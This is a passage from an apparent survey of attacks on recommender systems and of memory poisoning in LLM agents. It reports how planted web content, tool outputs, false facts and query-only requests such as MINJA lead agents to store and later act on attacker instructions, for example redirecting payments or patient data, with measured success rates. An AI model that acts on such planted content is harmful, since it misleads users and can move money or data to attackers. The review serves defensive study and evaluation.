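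Williams and colleagues also tried a recommender that groups similar users into clusters and compares each user with the clusters instead of with individual users. It resisted small segment attacks better than the item-based system, and its predictions stopped shifting once fake profiles exceeded about 5% of users.

*Towards trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), a longer follow-up study by the same research group, also used GroupLens film ratings. It found the item-based approach far more robust overall, according to a summary by the software engineer Greg Linden, *Attacking recommender systems* (2007). Together with the horror-film result, this suggests that the choice of algorithm can make a broad attack much less effective but still leave a narrow one worth attempting.

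### Generated profiles

The early attacks leave obvious traces. Fake profiles built from average ratings show no particular tastes, and those in a segment attack all rate the same few items highly and everything else poorly. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes AUSH, an attack system that avoids these traces by copying part of a real user's profile. It then adds ratings of a few chosen items and gives the target the highest rating.

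Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented its successor, Leg-UP, in *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*. One neural network, the generator, turns samples of real profiles into fake ones, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell the fakes from real profiles. Training rewards the generator for fooling the discriminator and for promoting the target in a surrogate, a recommender that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the real one.

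The attacker therefore needs to know exactly who rated what, but not how the real recommender works. Lin, Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because sites such as Yelp show users' rating histories publicly. The attack still requires far more information than a segment attack.

Experiments compared Leg-UP with seven other attacks on seven datasets and six recommenders, adding 50 fake users who each rated about as many items as an average genuine user. Leg-UP was the most effective attack in 30 of the 42 combinations of dataset and recommender, and the much simpler segment attack was the most effective in eight. Success depended heavily on the recommender under attack. On MovieLens, the target items entered the top ten for 86% of users with one standard model but only 1.5% with another.

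Many recommenders also use personal details such as age, gender and occupation, which Leg-UP's fake profiles lack. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) extends Leg-UP by copying these details from real users and generating ratings to match. Before the attack, none of the five target films appeared in any user's top five recommendations. Adding fifty fake users put the most successful target in the top five for 57% of users.

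The extended attack also worked only against some recommender designs. In two versions of another recommender, it reached 13% of users when ratings had a direct path to the prediction but under 1% when personal details had a separate path. It failed against systems that use only ratings. An attacker who cannot see how a site combines its data might well build the wrong surrogate and fail.

None of these experiments attacked a recommender built on a language model. Such a system may read reviews and product descriptions as well as ratings, which gives an attacker more material to falsify. Wang and Du mention RAGAN, an attack that generates a matching review for each fake rating. Data Skeptic's podcast episode *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* describes attackers using language models to make fake reviews more convincing. Neither source shows how a language-model recommender would respond,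 and the percentages above can't be assumed to apply to one.

### How detectors find fake profiles

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for detecting attacks. Lam and Riedl's attacks targeted only 22 of 3,404 films, so none raised the recommender's average error by more than 0.023 stars. Detectors instead look for individual profiles with strange ratings, groups of profiles that are too alike, or sudden bursts of activity.

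Williams and colleagues measured how much each user disagrees with everyone else:

$$\text{WDA}_u = \sum_i \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar{r}_i|}{n_i}$$

For each item the user rated, the formula divides the distance between that rating and the item's average $\bar{r}_i$ by $n_i$, the item's number of ratings. If a film has four ratings that average 2 stars, a fake 5 adds 0.75 to the user's score. The same three-star gap on a film with 300 ratings adds only 0.01. The measure is therefore most sensitive for films with few ratings, which are also among the easiest to manipulate. A second measure is the gap between a user's highest ratings and the rest, which is as large as possible in a segment attack that uses only fives and ones.

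A classifier trained on these measures caught all nine fake profiles in a test with 943 genuine users, and wrongly flagged 0.7 genuine users on average. However, it had learned from examples of the same kind of attack, aimed at a different group of films. On a site with ten million genuine users, the same false-alarm rate of 0.07% would flag about 7,400 of them. If the site had only 1,000 fake profiles, most of the flagged users would be genuine.

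Similarity is another clue, because one attacker's profiles usually resemble each other more than real people's do. *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems* (Cheng and Hurley, 2009) describes a detector that uses this similarity to group fake profiles, and more varied attacks designed to defeat it. Timing can help when the ratings look normal. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2018) used the history of each item's ratings to pick out suspicious periods, such as a week in which an obscure film gets fifty ratings. An attacker can respond by adding ratings slowly, as the Amazon sellers did when they asked reviewers to wait ten days.

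Detectors can also look for an attack's effect on the recommender. Many recommenders represent each item as a list of numbers learned from its ratings. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) looks for suspicious shifts in those numbers. An attacker cannot easily avoid such shifts altogether, because the purpose of the attack is to change the item's numbers.

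Generated profiles weaken detectors that rely on ratings, because the discriminator trains the generator to remove the differences these detectors measure. On MovieLens, a detector with high precision and recall against most older attacks caught only 36% of Leg-UP's fakes, and two-thirds of the users it flagged were genuine. On Amazon car-product ratings, it caught under 2%. That second figure is not due to Leg-UP alone, since the detector missed almost every type of attack on that dataset, where a fake user had only about four ratings to analyse.

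Making fake accounts look ordinary can weaken an attack. When Lin, Chen and colleagues removed the discriminator, which pushes the fakes to resemble real users, the share of MovieLens users who saw the target in one recommender's top ten rose from 18% to 56%, but the detector then caught 46% of the fakes. This suggests that even an imperfect detector can be useful, because it forces the attacker to accept a weaker effect or create more accounts.

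Wang and Du's fake users may even have been too ordinary. They used an anomaly detector that ranks users by how unusual they look, and it ranked a random fake above a random genuine user about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Wang and Du count this as success for the attacker, but an operator who knew about the pattern could reverse the ranking to look for suspiciously typical users, which would be right in about 70% of such pairs.

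### Costs and defences missing from simulations

Simulations are good evidence about mechanisms because the researcher varies only the attack. Any change in the recommendations must therefore come from the fake profiles or from chance variation in training. Simulations show convincingly that a few fake profiles can have a large effect, that the effect depends on the algorithm, and that an average over all users can hide it.

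Simulated attacks provide much less evidence about whether an attack would be profitable. Fifty simulated accounts cost nothing, but, as Lin, Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some shopping sites accept ratings only from buyers. On such a site, fifty profiles with four ratings each would require 200 purchases, or about $5,000 at $25 each, before any resale of the goods. An Amazon seller who refunds reviewers for buying its own products gets the sale price back, but most of the ratings that make a generated profile look real are for other companies' products.

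The tests also lack identity checks. The detectors in the Leg-UP tests and in Wang and Du's work used ratings and, in one case, personal details, but not payment cards, network addresses, devices or account creation times. "Undetectable" in these papers therefore means undetectable from that limited information, and fifty accounts that all appear just before the recommender retrains might be easy to spot with the missing data.

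These simulations also don't include anyone responding to the attack. A real operator could slow down new accounts, delete suspicious ratings or change the algorithm, and disappointed customers might correct an inflated score. Outsiders know little about how well such measures work because, as Data Skeptic notes, companies rarely publish data on attacks and detection. After a long-time MovieLens user became convinced that shilling of new films was common there, Lam and Riedl looked for real cases and found no evidence of it.

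It is also unclear how these attacks scale to larger sites. Fifty fake users are about 5% of a dataset with 943 people, while 5% of a site with 100 million users is five million accounts. An attacker might need roughly that share to target a popular item, but fifty accounts could be enough on a site of any size if only eight people have rated the item.

### Lessons for agent memory

An agent's memory and a neighbourhood-based recommender both search for the stored records closest to the current case, but a single false note may be enough to mislead an agent.

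Targeting a narrow group should help a memory poisoner for the same reasons it helps a shiller. A false note about paying Holt Packaging competes with few other notes and does not appear in the hundreds of unrelated tasks where somebody might notice it. An operator who tests the assistant on a broad sample of work would see almost no difference, just as the average error on MovieLens barely changed. Tests should therefore report results separately for each kind of task and group of users, especially where a single mistake could do serious harm.

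Items with few ratings are sometimes, but not always, easier for attackers to promote. With one recommender on MovieLens, the AUSH attack put randomly chosen films into the top ten for 18% of users, and films with at most one rating into the top ten for 51%. On Amazon car products, the share of users fell from 5% to 1% when the targets were rarely rated. A lack of genuine entries probably helps attackers more in agent memory, because the first note about a supplier may be the only relevant one the search can return. Retrieving more notes will not help if no genuine ones exist. Lam and Riedl suggested seeding new items with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. A company could similarly load verified supplier details before its assistant starts taking notes from the web.

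Item-based recommenders suggest a further safeguard. Strangers can influence which of Nora's ratings the system uses, but they can't change the ratings themselves. A purchasing assistant could similarly use shared notes to find the right supplier but take the account number only from the company's own ledger. A false note might still lead the assistant to pay the wrong supplier, but it could not add the attacker's bank account to the list of possible recipients.

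## Laboratory attacks through content an agent reads

Researchers test memory poisoning much as they test shilling. They plant a false or malicious passage in something an agent will read, let the agent finish its task and save its notes, and then give it new tasks that don't contain the passage. They can look for traces of the passage in the agent's stored memory, in the notes it retrieves and in its later actions.

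### Four stages from page to harm

The chance of harm in the Holt Packaging example was the product of the chances of storage, retrieval and action. Consolidation adds another stage between storage and retrieval, because it might shorten the assistant's note to "Holt: packaging, good prices" and lose the false account number. For any one later task:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{survives} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{survives}) \times P(\text{acts} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

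The vertical bar means "given that the previous stage succeeded". Most experiments measure what is in the store after the system has rewritten its notes, so their insertion rates combine the first two stages.

Making poison easier to retrieve can make it less likely to be stored. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four published attacks on four memory systems. Adding words to help later searches find the poison lowered the storage rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems also removed some of those words when they rewrote the text. Searches found the original text 93.1% of the time when the team placed it directly in the store, but 77.9% of the time after the memory system had processed it. Multiplying the best storage rate from one experiment by the best retrieval rate from another would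 therefore exaggerate the danger.

Whether a false approval survives when an agent summarises its conversation depends heavily on the software. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that summaries attributed false approvals to the user in 87–100% of trials with five coding agents and in none with four others. When the conversation was realistically long, an agent acted on these approvals in only about 20–40% of trials.

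An attacker can also split an attack across several entries. One note might say that Holt now bills through its Leeds office, and another might give an account number for that office. *MemPoison* includes such attacks among its 1,227 test cases, along with single false entries and entries that matter only in a particular later situation. Without defences, the ten models it tested gave the attacker's intended response in about 55–67% of cases. The study removed retrieved entries singly and in pairs and compared the responses to find out which entries were responsible. A split attack has more chances to fail because the search must return the pieces together, but a filter that checks one entry at a time may not flag any of them.

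### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents MPBench, a benchmark that focuses on how poison gets into an agent's memory. It distinguishes four write channels. An agent may obey a direct command to remember something. It may follow a standing policy, where the developer's instructions tell it to save relevant information and the model decides what qualifies. It may summarise a conversation into memory when the conversation gets too long or the session ends (compaction). Or it may write up a completed task as a procedure to reuse. The attacker's text determines what the agent saves in the first channel, but in the other three the attacker has to influence the model's judgement about what is worth keeping.

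The benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. Dash and colleagues ran them on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the language model GPT-OSS-120B. The first two classes in the table use direct commands, the third uses compaction, the fourth and fifth use the standing policy, and the sixth uses procedure writing, which OpenClaw does not support.

| Attack class | What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: acted on if stored |
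|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Compaction poisoning | One claim repeated until the summary treats it as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Fact injection | A plausible false statement, with no instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
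| False precedent | An invented record of a task that went well | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill insertion | A harmful step in a task that the agent turns into a procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The paper calls the first measure "attack success rate" and the second "retrieval success rate". Its retrieval success rate counts later behaviour, and only in cases where the agent had stored the poison, so it is not comparable with retrieval rates from other studies. Multiplying the two rates within each class gives the share of all attempts that led to harm. This share averages about 5% across classes for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

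On OpenClaw, conditional commands got into memory almost four times as often as explicit ones. But the agent later acted on them much less often, so the two attacks succeeded at similar rates, about 9% and 8% of attempts.

Both systems used the same model, so the gap between them comes from the surrounding software. HERMES saves information more freely, and an attacker can easily reach its compaction threshold of 2,200 characters. It also places its saved memory in the model's instructions at the start of every session, so the model sees a poisoned entry without a search. In OpenClaw, a stored entry reaches the model only if the agent searches its memory. The features that make HERMES vulnerable are also useful, since an agent that remembers more and looks things up automatically should be better at long projects.

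The Holt page is an example of fact injection. That attack succeeded from start to finish in about 0.5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES, so the risk to a purchasing assistant depends largely on which system the company installed. Real rates could be higher, because in the email, Slack and web tasks the benchmark gave the agent the poisoned text directly, labelled it as external data, and told the agent not to trust it. An agent that fetches its own pages may get no such warning.

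### False facts about a user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning. A user asks an assistant about a document, and the document causes the assistant to save a false fact about the user. The fact stays unused until a later request makes it relevant. For example, a marketing page could make the assistant remember that the user likes a certain brand of drink. A more dangerous false memory might be that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular server.

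The team wanted one piece of wording that would work with many documents and false facts. One language model proposed versions, and another examined the failures and suggested changes. The team then tested the resulting wording on 700 pairs, each with one document and one false fact. In 500 pairs the fact was meant to change what the assistant said, and in the other 200, what an agent did.

For the later stages, the team tested each of six models on 400 of these facts, treating each fact as already in memory so that even a model that rarely stored the poison would have enough cases to study. Half of the later requests were related to the false fact and half were not. The table gives the range across the models.

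| Stage | Measured as a share of | Facts meant to change answers | Facts meant to change actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | All document–fact pairs | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Retrieval, related request | Facts already in memory | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieval, unrelated request | Facts already in memory | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Action, related request | Sessions in which the model could see the fact | 42–85% | 60–89% |
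| Action, unrelated request | Sessions in which the model could see the fact | 0–6% | 6–17% |

The storage figures are for assistants that write their own memories. Storage rates were mostly lower when a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to save. The retrieval figures are for a system in which a language model selects relevant memories. A search that always returned the five closest matches was much less selective about facts meant to change the assistant's actions, returning them for 98–99% of unrelated requests.

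The 60–89% figure in the paper's abstract is the chance that an agent acts on a false fact already in its context. Pulipaka and colleagues also calculate the attack's overall success rate, from document to action, counting failed storage as failure. When the false facts were meant to change answers and the requests were related to them, GPT-5.4 stored 94% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 72%. The attack still succeeded more often against Claude, at 52% compared with 41%, because Claude used 83% of the false facts it retrieved and GPT-5.4 used only 46%.

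The facts meant to change actions produced the opposite pattern. Claude stored only three of 100, then retrieved and acted on all three, for an overall rate of 3%. The other four models in this calculation had overall rates of 60–66%. Claude's protection here came almost entirely from not storing the facts, so it would not help if a poisoned entry reached Claude's memory by another route.

The team also tried some attacks by hand on commercial websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The results confirm that real products can store such memories, but they can't be used to estimate how often an untested attack would work, because these attacks had already succeeded in the laboratory.

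### Stored poison that fails the first time

When models did not act on a false fact, most of them ignored it and gave the user a normal answer with no warning, and the entry stayed in memory.

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested planted instructions on agents across seven models. The agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs but achieved the attacker's objective in only 32.4%. In about half of all runs, the agent saved something but the attack failed.

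Some of those failures were only delays. When the poison was in memory but had done no harm, the team made another suitable request in a new session. With one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of stored instructions that had succeeded at least once rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-Flash, it rose only from 8.5% to 18.3%. A high insertion rate is therefore poor evidence of immediate harm, but a stored entry may still cause harm after a harmless session. Measuring the danger properly requires following an agent through many later tasks.

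### MemoryDojo's long sequences

Yang and colleagues designed MemoryDojo to do this. Its 155 task sequences come in three sets. In 93, the agent works in a single area: office documents and email, travel, banking, or Slack. Another 31 mix all four areas and contain up to 60 tasks. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences, but first fill the memory with an average of 48 ordinary conversations between a user and an assistant.

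Each run contains one poisoned observation, a passage added to the result of a single tool call, usually during the first task. The passage contains an instruction to do something easy to detect, such as transfer $10 to a certain account, email a certain address or recommend a certain hotel. The attacker does nothing more, and the agent carries on with legitimate tasks.

The benchmark compares five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes about whole sessions. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and relations. Letta has a searchable archive plus a small "core memory" that the agent always sees. Mem0 extracts separate facts. Memora does too, but links them to records of the original sessions. The results below are for sequences in one area, with GPT-5.6-Luna and an unoptimised passage.

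| System | Runs in which it stored the poison | Later tasks in which it retrieved the poison | Action when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

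A-MEM retrieved the poison in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those. The share of later tasks affected is therefore:

$$0.8984 \times 0.2339 \approx 0.21$$

MemoryDojo's retrieval rate covers later tasks in every run, including runs in which the system stored nothing. It already reflects storage failures, so including the 98.9% insertion rate in this calculation would count those failures twice. The sleeper-memory study calculates retrieval only for facts in memory, so its figures do need to be multiplied by the insertion rate.

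Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, but the share of later tasks it affected in those four ranged from 7.8% to 21.0%. Most of that difference arose at retrieval. In one banking run the team inspected, Graphiti had saved the passage word for word, but its search returned only relations from the graph, none of which contained the passage. Memora could retrieve poison that its search had not found. If the search returned a harmless fact, Memora could follow the fact's link to the original session and bring back the poison stored there.

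The last two columns show that Graphiti's poison affected more runs than Letta's but fewer tasks. Based on the number of tasks in the benchmark, an affected run contained roughly two harmful tasks on average with Graphiti and about seven with Letta. This is probably because Letta can promote an entry to core memory, where the agent sees it in every session. A company using Letta might have fewer incidents, but each could last much longer.

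MemoryDojo also measures how often poison spreads to new entries. In about 40% of the tasks where A-MEM retrieved poison, at least some of it came from entries written or changed after the original attack.

### Optimised attacks and full stores

Those results used a passage that was not tailored to the memory system. For a stronger test, Yang and colleagues gave a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of each system and had it revise the passage over several rounds. They used separate artificial tasks for these rounds and told the model after each one whether the poison had failed in storage, retrieval or action.

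Optimisation helped the attack most where the agent already saw the poisoned passage but often did not follow it. The share of later tasks affected rose from 15.3% to 46.3% on Letta and from 21.0% to 44.0% on A-MEM. Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, so most of the increase came from the agent acting on the poison more often when it saw it, in 64% of tasks rather than 24%. Mem0, which had often lost the poison while extracting facts, also stored it more often. Graphiti hardly changed, at 9.3%, because its search still missed the poison most of the time.

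A stronger attack could also be easier to notice. On Letta, the agent completed 69% of ordinary tasks correctly with the original passage and 54% with the optimised one. But on Memora, the share completed correctly went up with the optimised passage.

All these runs began with an empty memory, which helps an attacker. The next table compares the mixed sequences with and without the 48 earlier conversations.

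| System | Poison retrieved: empty → filled | Later tasks affected: empty → filled | Runs affected: empty → filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

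Letta had been the most affected system, measured by tasks, but now showed no later effect. It still stored the poison in 96% of runs, so measuring storage alone would have made it look highly vulnerable. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to core memory and how it summarises new material. Consistent with this explanation, the share of Letta's later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% in a separate test when the optimised passage arrived halfway through a sequence in one area instead of at the start, while Mem0's share rose slightly.

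If this is right, a Letta store is most vulnerable when it is new, which strengthens the case for loading genuine material first. But the zero in this test doesn't show immunity, because it covers only 31 sequences, with four attack objectives each, and a single model. The attack was also optimised only against stores that started empty, so an attacker who optimised against full ones might do better.

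In Memora, the poison had some effect in 45.16% of runs but in only 5.32% of later tasks. The rates differ because each run had about 21 later tasks, and an affected run contained between two and three harmful ones on average. The per-run figure matters more for an attacker who needs one fraudulent payment, while the per-task figure matters more for one trying to bias every recommendation.

These comparisons are between complete products that differ in more than how they organise memory. Mem0, for instance, returned up to 20 results per search, and A-MEM only five. Results also depend on the model, so the figures for one memory system cannot be carried over to an agent that uses a different model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the optimised poison in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved the poison less often, but the agent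 acted on it far more.

### Chosen tasks and automated judges

All these rates apply only when the agent reads the poisoned content. In practice, an attacker has to get a page into the agent's search results or a message into its inbox, and none of these experiments measures how often that happens.

The averages also depend on which later tasks the researchers chose. In MemoryDojo's mixed sequences, A-MEM retrieved the poison in 82% of tasks in the area the attack targeted and 66% of other tasks. The agent then acted on it 27% of the time in the targeted area and 5% of the time elsewhere. A benchmark with more tasks from the targeted area would produce a higher average even if the agent were the same.

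It can also be difficult to tell whether an attack succeeded. MemoryDojo uses a language model to look for poison in memory and counts even a fragment of the passage as stored, which may help explain why so many insertion rates are close to 100%. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their automated judge with human reviewers. The judge was right about agents' actions 97.5% of the time. Agreement was weaker on whether a false fact had influenced a conversation, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues found language models too unreliable for judging whole sessions and wrote fixed rules instead, such as checking whether the agent sent a certain value to a certain address. In an audit of 100 sampled cases, reviewers working independently agreed 97% of the time, both on whether the rules were correct and on whether the attack had succeeded. Results about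 payments and emails therefore deserve more confidence than results about subtle bias in advice.

Finally, the attacker's objective affects the result, though studies disagree about whether false facts work better than instructions. In MPBench, agents were less likely to store a plausible false statement than a conditional command, and less likely to act on it afterwards. Li and colleagues also found that agents stored false information somewhat less often than instructions, but it achieved the attacker's objective more often, in 40.7% of memory runs compared with 32.4% for planted instructions.

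The difference may come from what the agent was asked after the attack. MPBench followed up with a question on a related subject, which the agent could often answer without the false statement. Li and colleagues made requests that depended on the corrupted value. For example, when asked to delete a product whose saved ID the attacker had changed, the agent followed the instruction but deleted the wrong product. A request to pay Holt is closer to Li and colleagues' test, because the assistant cannot prepare the payment without an account number.

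## Laboratory evidence on memory shared between users

When many people share an agent's memory, an attacker can sometimes poison it with just an account, without needing a poisoned web page. The agent also learns from the attacker's requests and may reuse what it learned when someone else asks a similar question.

### Poisoning by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user who can send requests and read the replies, but can't edit the memory or change other users' requests. The attack works only if the agent keeps a single memory for all users. Dong and colleagues argue that this design is common because agents need many examples of past work. *MemPoison* mentions medical assistants whose summaries of patient visits are open to several care providers.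 If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account or impersonate the victim.

The agents in these tests save each request together with the reasoning they used to answer it. For a new request, they retrieve the three to five most similar old ones and treat them as worked examples. Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data:

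1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false claim that A's data has moved to B's record.
2. The agent accepts the claim, begins its reasoning by redirecting the question to B, and saves the request and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter version of the claim. The agent retrieves its own earlier example, which supplies what the shorter version leaves out. After four or five rounds, the request contains no false claim, but the agent's reasoning still redirects it to B.
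4. Another user asks about A. The question closely resembles the saved one, so the agent retrieves the example and looks up B.

The gradual shortening matters because the search compares requests, and a saved question with a long, odd claim attached would be a poorer match for an ordinary question.

Dong and colleagues attacked three agents. One looks up hospital data in the MIMIC-III and eICU databases, one shops on a simulated website, and one answers multiple-choice exam questions. For each row of the table, they tried nine swaps, such as replacing one patient with another.

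| Agent | Model | What the attacker changes | Insertion rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | The patient | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical, eICU | GPT-4 | The medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4 | The product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | The product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | The answer | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | The answer | 100% | 68.9% |

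The insertion rate here is the share of the attacker's requests for which the agent produced the intended reasoning. The attack success rate is the share of later test questions for which it did so again. These questions all mentioned the patient, medication, product or term under attack, so the rates do not measure the agent's overall performance. On unrelated questions, average performance fell by less than two percentage points for the medical and shopping agents and by ten for the exam agent.

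The shopping agent saves only requests that it carried out correctly, and in this design it relies on the user's feedback to identify them. This check doesn't protect against attackers, because they judge their own requests. Even the weak rules of the ERC-8004 registry forbid owners to rate their own agents.

### Competition from genuine entries

The attacker's 10 or 15 requests arrived in random order among 30 or 50 from ordinary users. None of the ordinary requests concerned the targeted item, so the poisoned entries had little direct competition.

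Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent with two smaller models and varied what was already in memory. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, with 50 different wordings of the false claim. Some runs started with an empty memory and others with six genuine entries, two of them about the patient under attack.

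| Memory at the start | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: insertion | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: insertion | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 27% | 7% | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 100% | 38% | 98% | 27% |

This agent's search compares requests by counting the characters that must change to turn one into another. A clean question about the patient is closer to other clean questions about the same patient than to one containing a false claim and a second patient's number. When the agent retrieved only three entries, genuine ones could therefore displace the poisoned ones. Raising the number of attacker's requests from two to four made no real difference.

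When the agent retrieved ten entries, the search could return all four planted entries along with the six genuine ones. Retrieving more entries made the agent easier to mislead, much as using a larger neighbourhood did for Lam and Riedl's film recommender.

The genuine entries affected the two models at different stages. GPT-4o-mini usually stopped producing the attacker's reasoning when the attacker asked for it. Llama still produced it, but followed the genuine examples when answering the clean question.

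This comparison is convincing because the model and the question stayed the same, but it covers only one pair of patients. Sunil and colleagues also argue that a real hospital's memory, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack, but the total number of records seems to be the wrong measure of that difficulty. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%, but on eICU it fell only from 96% to 89%, and in the shop it barely changed. They suspect that MIMIC-III differs because its questions are short and alike, so a question about one patient can match a question about another.

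A patient or supplier is probably better protected when the memory holds more genuine entries that resemble the victim's question. Even a memory with a million entries may have none about a patient who arrived this morning.

### Requests that work together

MINJA's early requests contain a false claim that a filter could look for. *MemIncept*, an attack presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, instead uses a set of requests that each look ordinary. It adjusts the requests so that together they lead the agent to the attacker's outcome, while keeping them close enough in meaning to a victim's likely questions that the search will return them. In tests on several agents, these sets worked much better than single planted records and about as well as openly malicious ones, and were hard for filters and human reviewers to spot.

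Colluding fake raters also post ratings that look ordinary on their own, but each rating has its own effect. If an attacker posts ten fake five-star reviews and the site deletes five, about half of the effect remains. The entries in a cooperative memory attack can depend on one another, like the two notes about Holt's Leeds office and its account number, so removing one might make the rest harmless.

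Fake raters usually need several accounts, because a site that counts customers gives little weight to one customer voting ten times. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a Sybil attack can influence any process that treats the number of agents as a signal. If an agent's memory doesn't record who caused each entry, it can't count the accounts behind its entries, so an attacker can supply all the poisoned entries from a single account.

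### One account or many

None of these attack experiments tests whether many accounts do more damage than many entries from one account. In MINJA and its replication, one user sends all the malicious requests. *MemIncept* increases the number of requests without adding users. Ahn and Chang used one malicious agent in a team of three, and it planted up to three records. On the questions about common misconceptions, those records changed 60% of otherwise correct team answers to the attacker's choice, even when the malicious agent was absent from the later task.

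Dong and colleagues suggest that several attackers could coordinate to get around a limit on requests per user, but they did not test this. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an attacker with a limited supply of identities, but through mathematical proofs about a system that counts endorsements.

Whether fifteen requests come from one account or fifteen should make little difference in a memory like the ones MINJA attacked, because the agent retrieves entries by similarity, regardless of who wrote them. Extra accounts would help an attacker if the system limited each user's requests or required several people to confirm an entry. An experiment on those systems would be much more informative, and should vary the number of accounts while holding the number of entries constant.

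Attackers with different aims might interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues poisoned a memory with one swap and then attacked it again with another. The second attack succeeded 30% of the time on MIMIC-III and 70% on eICU, compared with 50% and 87% without the earlier attack. These figures are tentative evidence because they come from one pair per database and 30 test questions each.

### Contamination without an attacker

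Shared memory can also mislead an agent when nobody intends it. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 34 instructions that make sense for the user who gives them but not for others. For example, one user tells the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests on a clinical dashboard. Another user later asks for the five most frequent lab tests, and the agent includes the cultures without mentioning it.

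The researchers tested the same kind of medical agent that MINJA attacked and an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace that could see everyone's past conversations. They paired each instruction from an earlier user with up to three related tasks and ran each task three times. The contamination rate is the share of these runs in which the instruction changed the result.

| What carries over to the next user | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
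|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a term | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| A way of processing data, such as rounding | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| A way of doing the task | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

The team wrote the instructions to conflict with later tasks, chose tasks related to those instructions, and kept only tasks that the agent normally completed correctly. A rate of 60% is therefore closer to the chance of an error once a conflicting instruction is in memory and a relevant request arrives. These rates can't be used to estimate how often shared assistants make errors at work.

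Most of the errors would have been hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user would at least know that something had gone wrong.

The memory's contents also affected how easily the team could remove an instruction. A language model that rewrote each interaction before saving it cut contamination on Slack to 6%, but only to 33% on eICU and 41% on MIMIC-III. The medical agent saves program code along with its notes, and the rewriting removed a rounding rule from the text but left it in the code, where a malicious instruction could presumably survive too.

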